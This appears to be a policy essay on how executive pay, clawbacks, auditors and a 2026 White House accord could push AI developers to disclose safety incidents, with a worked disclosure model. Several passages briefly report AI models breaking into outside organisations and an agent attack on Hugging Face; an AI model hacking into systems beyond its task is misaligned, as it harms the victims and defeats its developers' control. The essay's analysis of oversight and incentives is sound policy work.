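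AI developers could inflate the number of warnings they send, which is an output. Serious accidents are an end outcome, but they are too rare to show whether sharing is working. A target between the two could be the share of developers that still have a known flaw 30 days after one of them discovers it. No company could meet that target by itself, and independent evaluators could test for the flaw. The 30 days would have to start when the flaw first appears in the records of the developer that discovered it, and evaluators would need to search developers' records for flaws they never disclosed.

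## Pay at AI developers and a clause tied to shared commitments

A bonus of about NZ$60,000, which a New Zealand chief executive could earn, would hardly matter to the founders of AI developers because they own so many shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned about $20 billion of its shares at the price investors paid when the company listed in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If news of a safety incident lowered the share price by 1 per cent, he would lose about $200 million on paper, roughly 145 times his yearly salary. Executives would have to weigh any bonus for sharing incidents against losses of that size.

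### What Anthropic pays its leaders

Financial Express (2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025 and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received $16.41 million. Each package included $654,167 in salary. Most of the rest came as stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date, and options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. Dario Amodei's total also included $2.75 million for personal security.

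These awards have grown enormously. Anthropic valued the 2025 stock units at about $5.39 each when it granted them, but sold its shares at $83 in the listing. At that price, the recent awards to each of the Amodeis come to about $480 million:

| Award | Number | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Stock units, June 2025 | 1,717,000 | $143 million |
| Stock units, February 2026 | 2,374,010 | $197 million |
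| Options to buy at $17.66, February 2026 | 1,431,490 | $94 million |
| Stock units, July 2026 | 537,430 | $45 million |

The stock units required the executive to stay at the company while they vest, which takes about three years for the 2025 award, and the US securities regulator to declare the company's share registration effective. The regulator did so on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), so only the first condition remains. Neither condition concerns safety or incident sharing. Anthropic says it designed the awards to keep its leaders and align their interests with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026).

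Anthropic's clawback policy lets it recover pay after it has to correct its financial accounts, so an executive who hid a break-in could keep the money if the accounts were accurate. The severance agreements that the executives signed in October might even help such a person. If Anthropic dismisses one of the Amodeis without cause, it owes two years' salary and another 12 months of vesting. To discourage concealment, the board could start by stating in those agreements that hiding a safety incident counts as cause for dismissal.

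In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, even though the Amodeis' stock units still depended on the listing, which gave them an obvious reason to avoid bad news. But preparing to sell shares may also have made it riskier for the company to stay silent, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important.

### Pay at other developers

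Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. A second official figure for that year, "compensation actually paid", was $213.9 million because it includes changes in the value of shares he hasn't yet received. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) gives both figures. A safety bonus that looked generous compared with $10.9 million would be small compared with $213.9 million.

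Mint also reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, has promised Elon Musk special voting shares if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Boards can evidently attach almost any condition to shares, and a condition about sharing incident reports would be much easier to meet than these. Microsoft has come closest by tying part of its executives' pay to security, though executives can improve security without telling competitors anything.

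OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so it doesn't publish a comparable account of its executives' pay. That could change if it goes public, which Financial Express expects it to explore as early as 2027.

Some developers already have a financial interest in a competitor's safety. Alphabet owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic, and Amazon close to 11 per cent. Suppose a warning from Google spared Anthropic an incident that would have cut its $1.5 trillion value by 0.5 per cent, or $7.5 billion. Alphabet's share of the saving would be about $750 million. That is much more than any plausible bonus, but it would go to the company, and the engineer or executive deciding whether to send the warning would barely notice it. Nor does the shareholding give Anthropic's executives a similar reason to warn Google.

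### When employees risk their jobs by talking

Boards and auditors often depend on employees to tell them about a hidden incident, so contract terms that discourage employees from speaking up make it safer for a company to hide one. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its exit documents said it could cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. These terms worked like a clawback against people who spoke up. OpenAI dropped them after the press reported them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

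Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help read the agents' logs. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

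OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company insisted that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

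The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* compares the different reasons they say they were given. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Wang says it told her only that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove it and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal hard for an outsider to understand.

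OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders and most of its own employees can't tell who is right. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had punished people for raising concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it, so the denial can't do much to reassure staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they're now afraid to talk to outside groups. He also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but that doesn't seem to have happened, since OpenAI signed a contract with METR in November.

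Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has made a start by telling its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. An Anthropic engineer who wants to tell METR about a near miss can at least check whether it falls under one of the exceptions.

### What the White House accord asks of companies

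A clause in an executive's contract needs a commitment to refer to, and the most prominent recent one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the single page commits each company to:

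- monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems unintentionally
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and fixing any problems
- have an independent outside auditor assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or require a single method of testing. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the others about an incident. The companies do promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could add that requirement later.

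The accord also isn't a full joint commitment. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so Google can keep its promise even if OpenAI doesn't. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, didn't sign.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is supposed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the January date.

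A board could tie bonuses to these dates now, but executives could meet all of them without sharing any incidents. The January standards are a better opportunity. If they defined which incidents a company must share and required auditors to check that it had, a pay clause could tie bonuses to the auditor's finding.

### When does disclosure pay?

Suppose an executive who holds company shares worth W learns of an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Disclosing the incident lowers the shares' value by a fraction x but earns the executive a bonus B. If the executive hides it, it still becomes public with probability q. In that case, the shares fall by a fraction y and the company claws back an amount C.

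Disclosure costs the executive xW − B. Hiding the incident costs q(yW + C) on average. An executive who cares only about money will therefore disclose if

xW − B ≤ q(yW + C),

which rearranges to

B + qC ≥ (x − qy)W.

The right side is what the executive would gain by keeping quiet if the contract had no terms about incidents, and the left side is what the contract must contribute to cancel that gain.

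A value of $1 billion for W is realistic even for an executive who didn't found the company. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024, and at the listing price they were worth about $1.1 billion before tax. With W at $1 billion and x at 0.5 per cent, disclosure costs the executive $5 million. If y is 1 per cent and q is 0.2, hiding costs $2 million on average, so the contract has to make up the $3 million difference. A bonus of $1 million leaves $2 million for the clawback to cover. Because the clawback applies only one time in five, it has to be at least $10 million.

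The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Smallest clawback that works |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| No bonus | $15 million |
| Chance of discovery falls to 0.1 | $30 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.4 | None, because the bonus is just enough |
| Late discovery lowers the shares by 3% | None, and no bonus either |
| The executive holds $20 billion in shares | $295 million |

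If dismissals like those at OpenAI frightened employees enough to halve the chance of discovery, the clawback would have to triple. Protecting staff who talk to auditors could therefore be worth more than a larger bonus. In the fifth row, qy is greater than x, so the executive is better off disclosing even without a special contract.

The last row roughly matches Dario Amodei's position. Anthropic could in principle put $295 million at risk, because his stock units from 2025 and 2026 were worth about $384 million at the listing price. But he can collect more of them each quarter, so the company would have to hold some back. Nearly all his wealth is in about 240 million shares he already owns, according to Mint's *IPO*, and a clause about future awards can't cover those.

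Nobody knows the real values of x, y and q. A 0.5 per cent fall in the share price would have cut Anthropic's value at its listing by $7.5 billion, which seems a lot for a minor break-in. A confidential warning to other developers through a trusted intermediary should also hurt the share price less than a public announcement. If x were only 0.1 per cent, the executive in the example would be better off sending the warning even without a bonus or clawback.

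Serious incidents are harder to address with a pay clause, but mainly when they're easy to hide. Suppose disclosure would lower the share price by 10 per cent and late discovery would lower it by 12 per cent. With the same bonus and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the clawback has to be $375 million, more than a third of everything the executive holds. If the chance of discovery is 80 per cent, $3.75 million is enough. An attack that shuts down a hospital would probably become public regardless of the executive's contract. An intruder's theft of an unreleased model might not, and a board would struggle to write a pay clause strong enough to get it disclosed.

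### Four ways to write the clause

A board has to decide what evidence the bonus or clawback will depend on. Each option below gives executives a different way to protect their pay without being more open.

| What pay depends on | Main advantage | How an executive could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Easy to count | Send trivial reports, or split one incident into several |
| Usefulness, as rated by the companies that receive the reports | Rewards detail that others can use | Trade high ratings with a rival, or share only other people's mistakes |
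| An auditor's finding | Can reveal incidents the company left out | Choose a lenient auditor, limit access, or keep incidents out of the records |
| Clawback only | Doesn't reward trivial reports | Avoid learning about incidents, or leave before they come out |

Paying executives per report is the worst option. With a bonus of $1 million for each report, an executive holding $1 billion in shares profits from reporting any incident that lowers the shares' value by less than 0.1 per cent. The bonus also rewards executives for having incidents, so they might leave a flaw unfixed if its incidents cost them little. A single yearly bonus would limit the damage, but an executive could still earn it with one trivial report.

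Having recipients rate the reports would encourage better ones. A warning that a testing firm had left its internet connection open would have scored highly in 2026, since four developers could have acted on it. But the recipients are competitors, so Google's staff could give OpenAI's reports low marks to hurt its executives, or the two companies could agree to praise each other. It would be safer to ask recipients what they changed because of a report and have an auditor check a few answers. Even honest ratings would not cover incidents a company never reported.

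An auditor who searches a random sample of the raw logs can find those incidents, so the board could base pay on the percentage of incidents found that the company had already shared. But under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who will probably want the contract renewed. A company can also limit what the auditor reads or publishes. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an assessment of OpenAI's safety systems. The signatories could reduce these problems by letting an intermediary assign the auditors and agreeing in advance on what the auditors may see.

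A clawback costs an honest executive nothing unless the board applies it by mistake, and it gives nobody a reason to invent incidents. But executives can protect themselves by staying ignorant. They might tell staff to bring them only confirmed incidents, or stop paying for searches of old test records. A clause that covers only incidents executives "knew" about would reward that ignorance, so it should also apply when they failed to carry out the searches the company had promised.

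A workable clause would combine several of these features:

1. The company holds back part of each executive's share awards for, say, three years after they vest.
2. When staff or the monitoring system identify an incident that meets the agreed definition, the company sends a report to an intermediary by a fixed deadline.
3. Every year, an auditor whom the company didn't choose searches a random sample of its logs.
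4. If the auditor, a whistleblower or a victim reveals an incident that the company withheld, the board cancels the shares it held back.
5. If nobody finds one, the executive gets the shares.

Cancelling shares that the company still holds is much easier than recovering money an executive has spent or paid tax on. Holding shares back also works for executives who leave, unless their severance agreement releases the shares early. Executives would probably ask for more pay in return for the delay, and shareholders would have to decide whether earlier warnings were worth the extra cost.

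### Could rivals agree on pay terms?

AI developers compete fiercely for executives and researchers. US antitrust authorities treat an agreement among employers to fix pay as illegal in itself, and can prosecute it as a crime. If the accord's signatories agreed that every chief executive would have $10 million at risk, an executive could argue that the companies had colluded to make the job less attractive at all of them. Having a good safety reason for the agreement might not be much of a defence.

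The companies would face less antitrust risk if they agreed only on what to share and how to audit it. Each board could then choose its own bonus and clawback without discussing the amounts with its rivals. An independent body could publish a model clause with the figures left blank. Lawyers would still worry, since plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow down AI, and Crowell & Moring thinks the accord's regular meetings may raise further antitrust concerns. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed might not help, because it has no provision on pay.

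Separate clauses would also avoid punishing one company's executives for another's secrecy, a risk with group assessments like New Zealand's. But a developer that adopted a clause alone would have to share its failures while its rivals kept theirs secret. To prevent this, each board could delay its clause until a set number of other signatories had adopted their own. The boards would need legal advice on this condition too, because it brings them closer to an agreement about pay.

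### Who could impose the clause on a founder?

Shareholders can sometimes press a board to change executive pay, but they have little power over a founder with most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes while owning less than 15 per cent of its shares, according to Weinberg, a business reporter. A shareholder proposal to put part of his pay at risk would fail unless he supported it.

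According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, so they could also defeat a proposal from investors. But a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and the board can change executive pay without a shareholder vote. The trustees receive fees and no shares, according to Weinberg, so they lose no money when a disclosure lowers the share price. Outside directors will have more at stake in the share price, because from 2027 they will receive $325,000 a year in stock awards.

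Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, chairs Anthropic's compensation committee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A Reuters article carried by KSL lists him as one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. He could learn about a hidden incident in one role and propose cancelling an award in the other, though he might hesitate to take hundreds of millions of dollars from founders he works with every month. Mowshowitz also argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

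Microsoft is a more promising target for shareholders because it has no founder with a controlling vote. But it didn't sign the accord, so a pay clause there would have to refer to another commitment.

The government has more power over founders than investors do. US stock exchanges already require listed companies to have a policy for recovering executive pay that was based on misstated financial results. Congress could require a similar policy for executives who conceal safety incidents, and apply it to private developers such as OpenAI. The policy would have to cover awards that vest over time, since these make up most of what Anthropic gives the Amodeis. With a law, the companies also wouldn't need to agree on pay terms among themselves.
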